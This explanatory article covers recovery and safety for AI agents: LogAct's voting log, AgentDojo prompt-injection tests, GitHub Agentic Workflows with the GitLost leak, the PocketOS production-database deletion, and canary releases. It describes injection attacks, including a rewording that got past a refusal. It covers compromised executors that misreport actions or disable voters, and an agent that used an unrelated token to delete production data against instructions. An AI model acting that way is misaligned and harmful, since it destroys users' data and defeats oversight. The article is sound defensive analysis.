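Many systems recover from a crash by replaying their log. In one common design, several machines each hold a full copy of the data and apply the same commands in the same order, so a replacement machine can catch up by replaying those commands. This doesn't work for an agent because its actions change a shared world, and replaying its log would resend every email and repeat every payment. A write-ahead log doesn't help either, because arbitrary code has no undo step.

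Restoring a checkpoint can also repeat an action, because the model may not write the same request twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 under a random reference number. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, which crashes it with a malformed reply. The restored agent pays again under a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check doesn't catch the repeat. In an experiment with simulated services, all 10 restores duplicated an action, while 10 runs without a restore duplicated none.

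Workflow systems such as Temporal record the result of each unpredictable step and reuse it when they replay. But a developer has to lay out the possible steps and their compensations in advance, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes.

LogAct uses replay where it is harmless. Because the log contains every model output, a restarted driver can rebuild its conversation without calling the model again. The voters and the decider can replay too, since they only read entries and write votes or decisions. If two deciders run at once, both write the same decision, and the executor ignores the second copy.

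When an executor restarts, it writes a special result entry instead of repeating its last action, and the driver passes that entry to the model. The model proposes actions to find out what happened, such as reading the log and listing the files that still exist, and then proposes to finish the job or undo it. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery. The voters vote on each proposal as they would on any other action.

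The log narrows the search because a LogAct agent has at most one action in progress. Every earlier action has a recorded result, so only the last intention is in doubt. That would probably be enough to avoid paying Bob twice, since the payment had finished before the crash. But if the executor crashed partway through running approved code to delete 40 files, the log wouldn't show how many it had deleted, and the agent would have to work that out from the disk.

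### How well agents recover from half-finished work

Balakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated recovery on a task of computing checksums, short fingerprints of data, for about 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until one run became unusually slow, and stopped that run after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the old agent's intentions, counted the lines in the output file, and found that the code was needlessly listing and sorting every file on a network drive. It rewrote the code and finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

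This case was easy because the output file showed exactly how far the work had got, and computing a checksum twice does no harm. The recovery agent also had instructions to fix any obvious cause of slowness. The log used the policy that commits everything by default, so the demonstration did not test whether voters would catch a bad repair.

Evidence from other agents is less encouraging. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. The agent typically saw an error message, rewrote the code and carried on. Of the 143 cases they could confirm and judge, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Nearly all the cases came from a shopping app, and most involved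 older or smaller models, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect. In others, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began, or ordered a product nobody had asked for. These agents did not use LogAct, but the breakdown suggests what its voters would have to catch. A simple rule that flagged repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the full sample but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because some harmful actions, such as a first deletion, don't repeat an earlier call. A stricter rule that blocked any call with the same contents as an earlier one would also have blocked about 250 writes that the tasks required. For example, an agent that has cleared a cart may need to add the same product again.

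An agent can also overlook evidence already in its record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This supports having a separate voter read the log instead of relying on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Neither the voter nor the agent can settle every case, because they can't observe an effect that hasn't happened yet, as Li proved for requests still in transit.

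### Consistency and safety

Balakrishnan and colleagues define separate properties for whether the log matches what happened and whether the logged actions are acceptable. A log can accurately record a disastrous action, or it can contain only acceptable actions while the executor does something else.

Let $I_1, I_2, \ldots$ be the committed actions in order. Let $E_0$ be the state of the environment at the start and $E_k$ its state after the executor has supposedly run the first $k$ actions. If nobody else changes the environment, the log and the environment are consistent when

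$$E_k = I_k(E_{k-1}) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $I_k(E_{k-1})$ is the state that would result from running action $k$ faithfully. In words, the executor did exactly what the log records.

The log is safe if running its actions faithfully would never break any condition in a set $S$ that a person has specified, such as "the latest backup still exists". If the voters approve deleting that backup and the executor deletes it, the log is consistent with the disk but unsafe. If they approve deleting /tmp/export.csv and the executor deletes the backup instead, the log is safe but no longer consistent with the disk.

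Voters can make mistakes, so they enforce only an approximation of $S$. Balakrishnan and colleagues use "enforced safety" for the weaker property that every committed action satisfies the rules the voters actually apply.

In practice, other people and programs also change the environment, so the definitions have to allow for their changes. Consistency then means that each action did what it should have in whatever state the executor found. Safety means that the agent's actions never turn an acceptable state into an unacceptable one, although others' actions might.

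A voter therefore can't rely on conditions staying the same until the action runs. It might approve the deletion of an old backup because a newer one exists, but another program could delete the newer one before the executor acts. A sound vote has to rest on the proposed code itself, for instance on whether it locks the folder and confirms that the newer backup is there before deleting anything.

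### When a harmful action gets through

Balakrishnan and colleagues analyze what could happen if the voters wrongly approve an action. The outcome depends on what the action can reach. In their design, the executor is the only component that runs model-written code, and it runs in a sandbox with access to the production systems it needs for its tasks. The driver, voters and decider sit in a separate zone that the executor cannot enter.

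The most common failure is an action that damages only the environment. For example, the voters approve deleting a file that turns out to be the only copy, and the executor deletes it. Isolation doesn't help, because every component has worked as designed. The log remains accurate, which helps the investigation but doesn't bring the file back. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest combining model voters with fixed rules, which a prompt injection cannot influence. They expect reasonable voters to keep the damage small, such as a change to one row of a table, though losing a single file can be serious if nobody has another copy. An operator can also restrict the sandbox, but that prevents useful work too.

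A worse case is approved code that alters the executor so that it misreports later actions. The code might also leave a program running in the background that deletes files without proposing the deletions. Every action on the log would still have been acceptable to the voters, but the log would no longer accurately record what happened in the environment. A compromised executor can report false results, but the log's permissions prevent it from forging a vote or a commit. Something outside the executor has to compare the log with the environment to catch the false results. Balakrishnan and colleagues say this is possible in principle but do not report building it. Their model voters could not do it by default because they have no access to the environment.

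The worst outcome is that the executor replaces the voters or the decider, or changes their rules, so that they approve everything from then on. The log may still be completely accurate, but the votes no longer check anything. To prevent this, LogAct runs these components on separate infrastructure under different identities and lets only voters write votes, so an executor cannot modify or impersonate a voter. Keeping model voters away from the environment also stops the executor from leaving instructions there for them to read. But the log can also contain such instructions. In the main test of the voters, the model voter read the results of earlier actions, which could include an attacker's text.

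The experiments used weaker isolation than the design calls for. The voters and decider ran as separate processes from the executor, but the driver ran alongside the executor. An executor that took over the driver could propose any action, although each proposal would still need votes. Of the three versions of LogAct that Balakrishnan and colleagues built, only LogClaw, which they wrote from scratch, can separate the driver from the executor. The version for Claude Code relies on a hook, a piece of code that runs before each action and waits for the vote. Code that disabled the hook would presumably bypass the vote.

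### The AgentDojo test

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. In the security tests, the agent comes across planted instructions while it works, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. They compared a protected model from 2024 with a newer, unprotected one.

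| Set-up | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| 2024 model, rule voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rule voter and model voter | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

With both voters, the agent's benign utility was 3 percentage points lower than with none, and it took 82% longer and used 13% more tokens. In the remaining 1.4% of attacks, the planted instructions required only a reply, so the agent proposed no action for the voters to review. LogAct records replies but doesn't put them to a vote, even though a false one can mislead the person who reads it.

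On its own, the rule voter blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only about half its tasks. The second voter was the same 2024 model, instructed to correct the rule voter's mistakes. LogAct consulted it only when the rule voter had rejected an action, and one vote in favour was enough to commit the action.

That policy recovers useful work at the price of weaker protection. Suppose the rule voter wrongly approves a harmful action with probability $r$, the model voter does so with probability $m$, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the action goes ahead is

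$$r + (1-r)m$$

if either vote is enough, and $rm$ if both are necessary. With $r = 1\%$ and $m = 5\%$, these come to about 6% and 0.05%. For useful actions the comparison is reversed. If the rule voter wrongly rejects 40% of them and the model voter 5%, the either-vote policy blocks 2% and the both-votes policy blocks 43%. An operator could require both votes for deleting a database and only one for deleting a temporary file.

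The low attack rate is weak evidence that the rules would stop new attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues produced the rules by having a language model study the 2024 model's runs on the same benchmark, and they call the result unsurprising for that reason. On this benchmark, switching to the newer model would have worked better than adding voters, because the newer model resisted every attack without them and completed more tasks. However, they suspect that its developer had trained it to handle known attacks like these.

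Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that AgentDojo's standard attacks have become too easy to block and that the benchmark needs stronger ones. They put a language model between the tools and the agent to remove suspicious instructions from the tools' output. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to zero, and benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

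The standard attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds stronger attacks by having a language model rewrite the planted text over six rounds. The model is told only how often each version succeeded. The rewritten attacks exposed large differences between defences that had looked equally good. PIGuard, a filter that blocks suspicious text, had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Defences that restrict which actions an agent may take generally held up better.

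LogAct's rule voter also restricts actions, so it might hold up better than a text filter, but its model voter looks more vulnerable. DRIFT, one of the defences that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts the agent's actions but also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Rewriting raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker who deceives the model voter in LogAct's two-voter arrangement does not need to get past the rules, because the model's vote overrides them. Balakrishnan and colleagues report no test using attacks adapted to their voters.

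## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a read-only agent with separately applied writes

LogAct's executor runs each approved action immediately, so it needs write access to the systems it changes. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can only read and request changes, and separate jobs make those changes after the agent exits.

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which store each project's files and their history. Its GitHub Actions service starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. Agentic Workflows adds a coding agent to those jobs, and the agent can use Copilot, Claude or Codex. Typical tasks include sorting bug reports, analysing failed tests and updating documentation (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the technical preview to February 2026, the public preview to June and the general release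 to 28 October. GitHub has published no adoption figures since then.

Each workflow is a single file with two parts. The header sets the agent's permissions, tools and network rules, and the body contains plain-English instructions for the agent. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions job. According to GitHub, edits to the body take effect on the next run, while edits to the header require recompiling the file.

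### From a public issue to a comment

Microsoft Research's *Safe Agentic Automation* gives a small example. The workflow starts whenever someone opens an issue, a post that reports a bug or makes a request. It lets the agent read and produce one kind of output, a comment. The instructions tell the agent to ask for more details if the issue is unclear.

Suppose a stranger opens an issue in a public repository that says only "The app crashes when I save." Following the sequence in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the run goes like this:

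1. Check the trigger. GitHub checks that the account behind the event may start this workflow and that the workflow has not expired.
2. Clean the input. Fixed code disarms HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites, cuts off very long text, and changes any "@name" so that it does not notify that person.
3. Run the agent. It reads the issue and the project's code, writes a comment asking which version the user has, and submits the comment as a request. The safe outputs system stores the request, and the agent exits.
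4. Scan the request. A second agent, with no permission to write, looks for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy violations. If it reports a threat, the workflow fails and publishes nothing.
5. Apply the request. A job that has permission to write to issues cleans the comment and posts it.

The stored requests form an outbox, and the job in the last step is the executor. The commit point comes when that job posts the comment.

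GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that each request returns an identifier, which confirms only that the system has recorded the request. The agent never finds out whether a comment it requested appeared. This is fine for a comment but would not work for LogAct's server restarts.

An agent can make one request depend on another, so that the second runs only if the first succeeds. But GitHub does not roll back requests that have already succeeded. If the agent opens an issue and then fails to post a comment that depends on it, the issue stays open. Atomix would then run a compensation, such as closing the issue.

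### What each control stops

Most of the controls are fixed rules. Only threat detection relies on a model by default.

| Control | What it stops | Fixed rule or model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed operation types | Any kind of write the author did not choose | Fixed rule |
| Limits on number | Floods of comments, issues or code proposals | Fixed rule |
| Content cleaning | Unwanted notifications, unsafe links and disguised HTML | Fixed rule |
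| Credential redaction | Known keys and passwords in stored files | Fixed rule |
| Author filter | Text from people the project does not trust | Fixed rule |
| Threat detection | Leaked credentials, malicious code and policy violations | Model, with optional fixed scanners |
| Isolated credentials | Theft of keys by the agent | Fixed separation |
| Network firewall | Traffic to sites outside an approved list | Fixed rule |
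| Logs | Nothing directly, but they help people investigate | Fixed recording |

By default, an agent can usually post only one comment or open one issue per run, although the workflow's author can raise these limits. GitHub also caps model spending at $10 per run by default. These limits prevent spam much better than they prevent leaks, because a single issue can hold 65,000 characters of text, plus ten attachments of up to 1 MB each under the default settings. The limits also apply to each run separately, so a stranger who opens ten issues may get ten comments.

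GitHub's *Under the hood* describes how a prompt injection could make an agent that can run commands search configuration files and logs for keys, then publish them in an issue. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment. A proxy outside the container adds the key to each request the agent sends to its language model, and a separate gateway holds the keys for its tools. Only the later jobs have write permission, so an attacker who took over the agent completely would still have no key that could change the repository. However, *Security Architecture* warns that other code in the container may be able to use the model through the proxy.

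Redaction collects the credentials that the workflow's configuration refers to and masks exact copies of them, leaving the first three characters visible. It would miss a key that the agent had encoded. It would also miss a password in an ordinary project file unless the workflow's author added a rule for it.

The author filter hides posts from the agent according to who wrote them. On public repositories, it admits only content from owners, members and collaborators by default. That would block most planted instructions, but a workflow that answers strangers has to read their posts, so its author may have to relax the filter. The filter acts on what the agent requests through the gateway, but the text of the issue that started the run can apparently reach the agent by another route, after the cleaning step.

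Threat detection is the most flexible check and probably the least predictable. By default, the second agent uses the same kind of model as the first, so the two may overlook the same things. It also has to read text that an attacker may have shaped, a weakness that the rewritten AgentDojo attacks exploited in other defences. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for credentials and Semgrep for dangerous code, whose rules an attacker cannot override with persuasive text.

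The logs cover each boundary that data crosses. The firewall records network traffic, the proxy records model requests, and the gateway records tool calls. GitHub also keeps the agent's prompts, its requests and its proposed code changes, so an investigator can compare what the agent read with what it asked to publish.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An agent with direct write permission can change the repository before a later job checks its work, though the compiler's strict mode rejects such permissions. In a custom job, the workflow author's own code handles the agent's requests, so the author has to get the checks right.

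### When a person has to approve

By default, the system publishes a comment once the request passes the checks, without requiring human approval. Rojas reports that authors can require a reviewer before any write job runs, which puts a person at the commit point.

A pull request, which proposes changes to a project's code, can be reviewed again after it is opened. The proposal is already visible, but the code does not enter the project until somebody merges it, so a mistaken proposal takes up some of a reviewer's time. A mistaken comment has its full effect as soon as it is posted, and deleting it does not help if someone has already read or copied it.

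Workflow authors can also automate the second review. An experimental output lets the agent request a merge, which goes through once the project's policy conditions pass. Another lets the agent approve an Actions run that is waiting for permission. These options move the commit point of a code change from a person's decision to configured conditions. A "safe output" can therefore be anything from a label on a bug report to new code in a finished product, depending on what the workflow author has allowed.

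### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test workflow that started when an issue was assigned to someone. The agent could read the issue, comment on it, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Noma's researchers posted an issue in a public repository that looked like a colleague's routine request after a customer meeting but included an instruction to the agent. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched an introductory file from a public repository and another from a private one, and the workflow published the contents of both in a public comment.

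The attacker needed no password and no access to the private repository. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the instruction when it appeared alone but followed it once a small rewording made it look like part of the existing task. Levi found the rewording by trying variations. A real attacker could do the same by opening more issues, although a run of odd requests might attract attention.

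Noma showed that the attack worked on the live service and published the run and the issue as evidence. It used its own repositories, so the test does not show that anyone lost data to this attack.

Most of the controls did not apply here. The workflow allowed comments, and the agent posted one. The private file was ordinary text, so it may have contained no credentials to redact or links to remove. The firewall could not block the text because it left through GitHub's own comment job. A check on who started the run would probably have identified the automation that assigned the issue, not the person who wrote it.

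Threat detection might have caught the leak, but if it was switched on, it did not block the comment. The second agent sees the stored requests, the proposed code changes and the original instructions, but not the live repositories, and a paragraph from a private repository's introduction can look just like one from a public repository's.

GitHub's separation of reading from writing worked as designed. The agent had no write permission and a separate job posted the comment, but the leak still happened. Staging a write does not limit what the agent has already read, and a permitted output can contain any information the agent has.

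Staging made it possible to stop the leak, because the comment waited in the outbox before publication. But the fixed checks at that stage covered the comment's type, number and form. They did not trace its contents to their source, which Cordon tries to do.

### A flaw or a misconfiguration

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability. He thinks it arose because the system did not strictly separate the operator's instructions from untrusted text. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers believe no code change can fix the vulnerability.

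In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) argues that the same solution is unavailable for prompt injection because users intend their input as an instruction. An agent that handles requests has to act on some of what strangers ask, so it can't ignore every instruction in an issue.

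Expert Insights puts more of the blame on the configuration. It describes an "over-permissioned workflow" and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording, and notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended giving agents as few permissions as possible. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* similarly says that the agent did only what it was authorised to do.

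GitHub does not appear to have said publicly which description is right. Noma says it informed GitHub before publishing. The Next Web reported that GitHub had not documented the problem, but Kiteworks says GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure.

GitHub's general documentation fits either view. *Security Architecture* attributes configuration failures to mistakes by the author, overly broad permissions, and limits in what the configuration can express. The product's home page lists private data and untrusted content among the factors that together make an agent dangerous.

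The misconfiguration argument is correct about Noma's workflow. If the agent had been unable to read private repositories, no wording could have made it publish their contents. But the product also let an author combine private reading with public posting. The strict mode described in *Security Architecture* rejects write permissions for the agent, wildcards in the list of approved sites, and outdated settings. It does not check whether an agent with access to private repositories can post in public. This looks like a gap in the design, since a compiler could detect that combination without judging any text.

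GitHub had already planned to address this with controls based on whether a repository is public or private, according to *Under the hood*. Rojas reports that the general release in October added isolated environments designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Isolation would address the gap more directly than better refusals by the model, though its effectiveness will depend on whether workflow authors use it.

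The workflow that asks for missing details is easy to fix. It needs only the issue and the public code, so its author can withhold access to everything else without affecting its work. An agent that answers customers in public using private documentation is harder to fix, because its job requires both reading private files and posting publicly. Its author could require a reviewer for every comment, but the reviewer would have to know which sentences came from private files and which of those the company was willing to publish.

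## Staging environments and gradual releases

GitHub runs its agents in a container with no key that could change a repository. Many other coding agents run on a developer's own computer, where they may find any key the developer has saved. To limit the risk, developers often have the agent work in a staging environment, a copy of the live system (production) for testing changes before they reach customers. Staging should be a provisional layer, because developers can throw away anything that happens there, but on 24 April 2026 an agent working in staging deleted a company's production database.

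### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account:

1. During a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage.
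2. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway instructions, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send a single deletion request. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
4. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

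Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which matches on the main points.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. The restored database no longer matched the records at Stripe, the payment service, which was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the database.

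Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back but does not say which copy it came from. Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters such as a data centre failure, so the data most likely came from those.

Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick when creating one. A narrower token might not have helped much, because most of Railway's limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do. If PocketOS had limited the token to production to manage the live site's domains, the token could apparently still have deleted the production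 volume.

PocketOS had told the agent not to guess, and Cursor's standing instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the instructions clearly did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that such instructions are advisory and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limits.

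Abdelwahab partly blames how agents work, arguing that a person knows the difference between production and staging while an agent often doesn't. But people make this mistake too. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had posted *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's support forum after deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

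### What a real boundary needs

PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task, but nothing confined it to the staging environment. Railway treated a valid token as sufficient authority, so the commit point came when it accepted the deletion request. If someone had made the same request through Railway's dashboard, the deletion would have become final only 48 hours later.

A real boundary between staging and production starts with separate credentials. The agent should have a key that works only in staging, and the production keys should be somewhere it cannot read. Limiting the agent's own key achieves little if a more powerful one is in a nearby file. Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. A customer can still give the agent access to the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the service's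 fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

Staging also needs its own data and its own connections to outside services. If a staging program uses the production database, a mistaken write changes production data. The same applies to payments. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, warns that artificial test traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers.

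Delayed deletion protects against mistakes that get past these barriers. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did on the dashboard. The owner can cancel a deletion during that time.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed almost immediately because its whole service depended on the volume. But a company that checks an archive only on weekdays could discover a Friday afternoon deletion too late, because a 48-hour window would close on Sunday afternoon. The delay also doesn't protect data inside a volume, since an agent with the database password could erase every booking without deleting the volume.

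Backups cover both cases, provided that the agent's credentials don't give access to them. After the incident, Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Even so, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states that these backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself, and recommends a separate export of the database for that. A daily export would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of bookings instead of three months.

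Railway's example stores the export either in another Railway storage area or with an outside provider. A token with power over the whole Railway account could presumably delete an export stored on Railway. The guide also suggests that the backup job delete old exports, so the job's key needs permission to delete. It would be safer to let the job add files but use a different key to delete them.

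Railway also recommends practising a restore and recording how long it takes and how old the restored data is. Without practice, a company may discover what its backups omit only when it needs them. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) describes a later incident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. The backups restored only part of the data.

### Releasing a new version gradually

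Even a perfectly isolated staging environment can't reveal every fault, because real customers do things that testers don't think of. Many companies therefore release new software to a small share of users first. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas.

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of the agent that handles changes of address:

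1. Preview. Engineers run the new version without letting it affect customers. They can give it invented requests, or copies of real ones, and discard its output.
2. Small share. They send 5% of real requests to the new version, the canary. The old version handles the rest and serves as the control group.
3. Comparison. They compare the two groups' errors, delays and other measures over the same period.
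4. Expansion or rollback. If the new version is no worse, they increase its share in stages. If it is worse, they return all requests to the old version.

Only the decision to release the version is provisional here. The version's effects are real from the second step onwards. If the canary sends a customer the wrong email, a rollback prevents more mistakes of this kind but does not recall the email.

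In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. With 5% of traffic, it raises the overall failure rate by only

$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 1\%.$$

Releasing a new version gradually protects users but also makes a fault harder to see, because a 20% rise among users of the new version may be only a 1% rise overall, which can look like ordinary variation. Engineers therefore have to measure users of the new and old versions separately.

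Engineers need the control group because other things change during a release. If they compared Monday's new version with Sunday's old one, they might blame the software for a difference caused by how people use the service on working days. Google calls before-and-after comparisons risky for this reason.

The choice of measures is at least as important. Google recommends no more than about a dozen, favouring those that track problems users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. These work well for a website but less well for an agent, because a request counts as a success even if the agent changes the wrong customer's address. The company would also need to count corrections and complaints, which may take days to arrive.

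A canary must also run for at least as long as one complete task. If an agent's tasks take six hours, a one-hour canary will end before any of them finish. Google suggests looking for crashes and outright failures in a small first stage, and for subtler problems in larger, later stages.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, automates most of this. According to Cloudflare, each team defines in advance what counts as success, how the release should expand and what happens if it fails. Software then follows the plan and rolls the release back if a step fails.

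There is little good evidence on how many incidents canaries prevent. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries prevent a quarter of all incidents, including most of those that affect users.

### How many requests it takes to see a fault

If a fault affects each request independently with probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

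$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

For a fault that affects 1 request in 1,000, 3,000 requests give

$$1-0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

In general, reaching 95% takes about $3/q$ requests. If a service handles 100 requests per second and sends 5% of them to the canary, the canary receives five per second, which gives the following waiting times.

| Fault affects | Canary requests for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
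| 1 request in 100 | 300 | 1 minute |
| 1 request in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 request in 100,000 | 300,000 | 17 hours |
| 1 request in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 7 days |

In ten minutes, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests would cause about three customer requests to fail under a gradual release, compared with about 60 under an immediate release to everyone.

A new fault can be hard to distinguish from failures that already occur. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 requests for other reasons, and the fault doubles that rate in the new version. In 3,000 requests, engineers should expect six failures instead of three. But the old version would produce six or more about 8% of the time by chance, so six failures would be weak evidence against the new one. In 30,000 requests, they should expect about 60 failures instead of 30, and the old version would almost never produce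 that many by chance.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the fault affects every request from 1 customer in 1,000, perhaps because their names contain an unusual character. If the canary's 3,000 requests come from only 100 customers, the chance of seeing the fault is just

$$1-0.999^{100} \approx 10\%.$$

A useful canary therefore needs a variety of customers as well as a large number of requests.

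### A change that skipped the queue

A company with a good gradual release system can still cause an outage by making a change outside it, as Cloudflare did on 5 December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers were gradually releasing a higher memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a separate configuration system that updates every server within seconds.

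Cloudflare had released the urgent change gradually, but it switched off the tool everywhere at once, even though that change probably could have waited. Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites that used an older part of Cloudflare's network with a common set of security rules returned errors to almost every visitor. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

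A canary would probably have caught this bug because the failures began immediately. If the change had first reached a representative 1% of servers, only about 0.28% of traffic would have failed. Cloudflare's automatic alerts led it to declare an incident within three minutes, but reversing the change took another 21 minutes. An automatic rollback could have shortened that delay.

Cloudflare had made a similar mistake less than three weeks earlier. In its postmortem of the 18 November outage, Cloudflare (2025) describes a gradual update to a group of database servers. But every five minutes, one of these servers generated a configuration file that went to the whole network at once. If the server already had the update, the file was bad, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered.

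In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished extending gradual release to configuration changes. Most of these changes now spread in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. Paying customers of one product are safer partly because free customers receive each update first.

### A trigger that never came up

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 was harder to prevent with a canary. According to Google's postmortem, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a feature on 29 May to the software that checks whether each request is within its customer's usage limits. Google released the new code region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release.

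Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty part within 40, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

$q$ was zero throughout the release, so no number of requests would have exposed the fault. The policy that did expose it was not released gradually. Google has promised to release such data in steps. It also believes it would have caught the bug in staging if it had put the feature behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on for a few projects at a time. That seems right only if the trial had included a policy with blank fields.

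The same problem could easily affect agents. A new version might handle thousands of address changes correctly and fail the first time a customer asks to merge two accounts. Engineers can test unusual requests in staging, but only the ones they think of.

### Damage that looks like a bad day

Some faults reduce quality slightly without causing obvious errors. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that reduced the quality of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says each change affected different users at different times, so complaints were initially hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first.

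*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it discarded reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. A test that never left a session idle for more than an hour could not have triggered the bug.

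Another change, an instruction to write less, reduced coding quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from such changes, and that its staff were using different versions from the public. Anthropic has promised broader tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change must run for some time before it reaches more users.

A small drop in the success rate takes a lot of data to detect. If a new version completes 77% of tasks instead of 80%, engineers would need about 3,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know whether each task succeeded, which is much harder to establish than whether a program crashed.

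### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the old program but not the data the new one changed. If the new version of the address agent writes wrong postcodes for an hour, those postcodes stay in the database after the rollback, and the warehouse keeps printing them on labels.

Restoring the whole database to its state before the release would remove the wrong postcodes, but also every correct change since. Railway's guide suggests a more careful method that uses a continuous record of changes to the database. The company creates a copy of the database as it stood just before the release, then uses it to restore only the damaged rows in the live database, which keeps running. The company must have turned on this recording beforehand, and the record goes back only about four weeks. If a slow fault goes unnoticed for longer, the company may have to rely on older, less frequent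 backups. It would still have to compensate for effects outside the database, for example by refunding customers whose parcels went astray.

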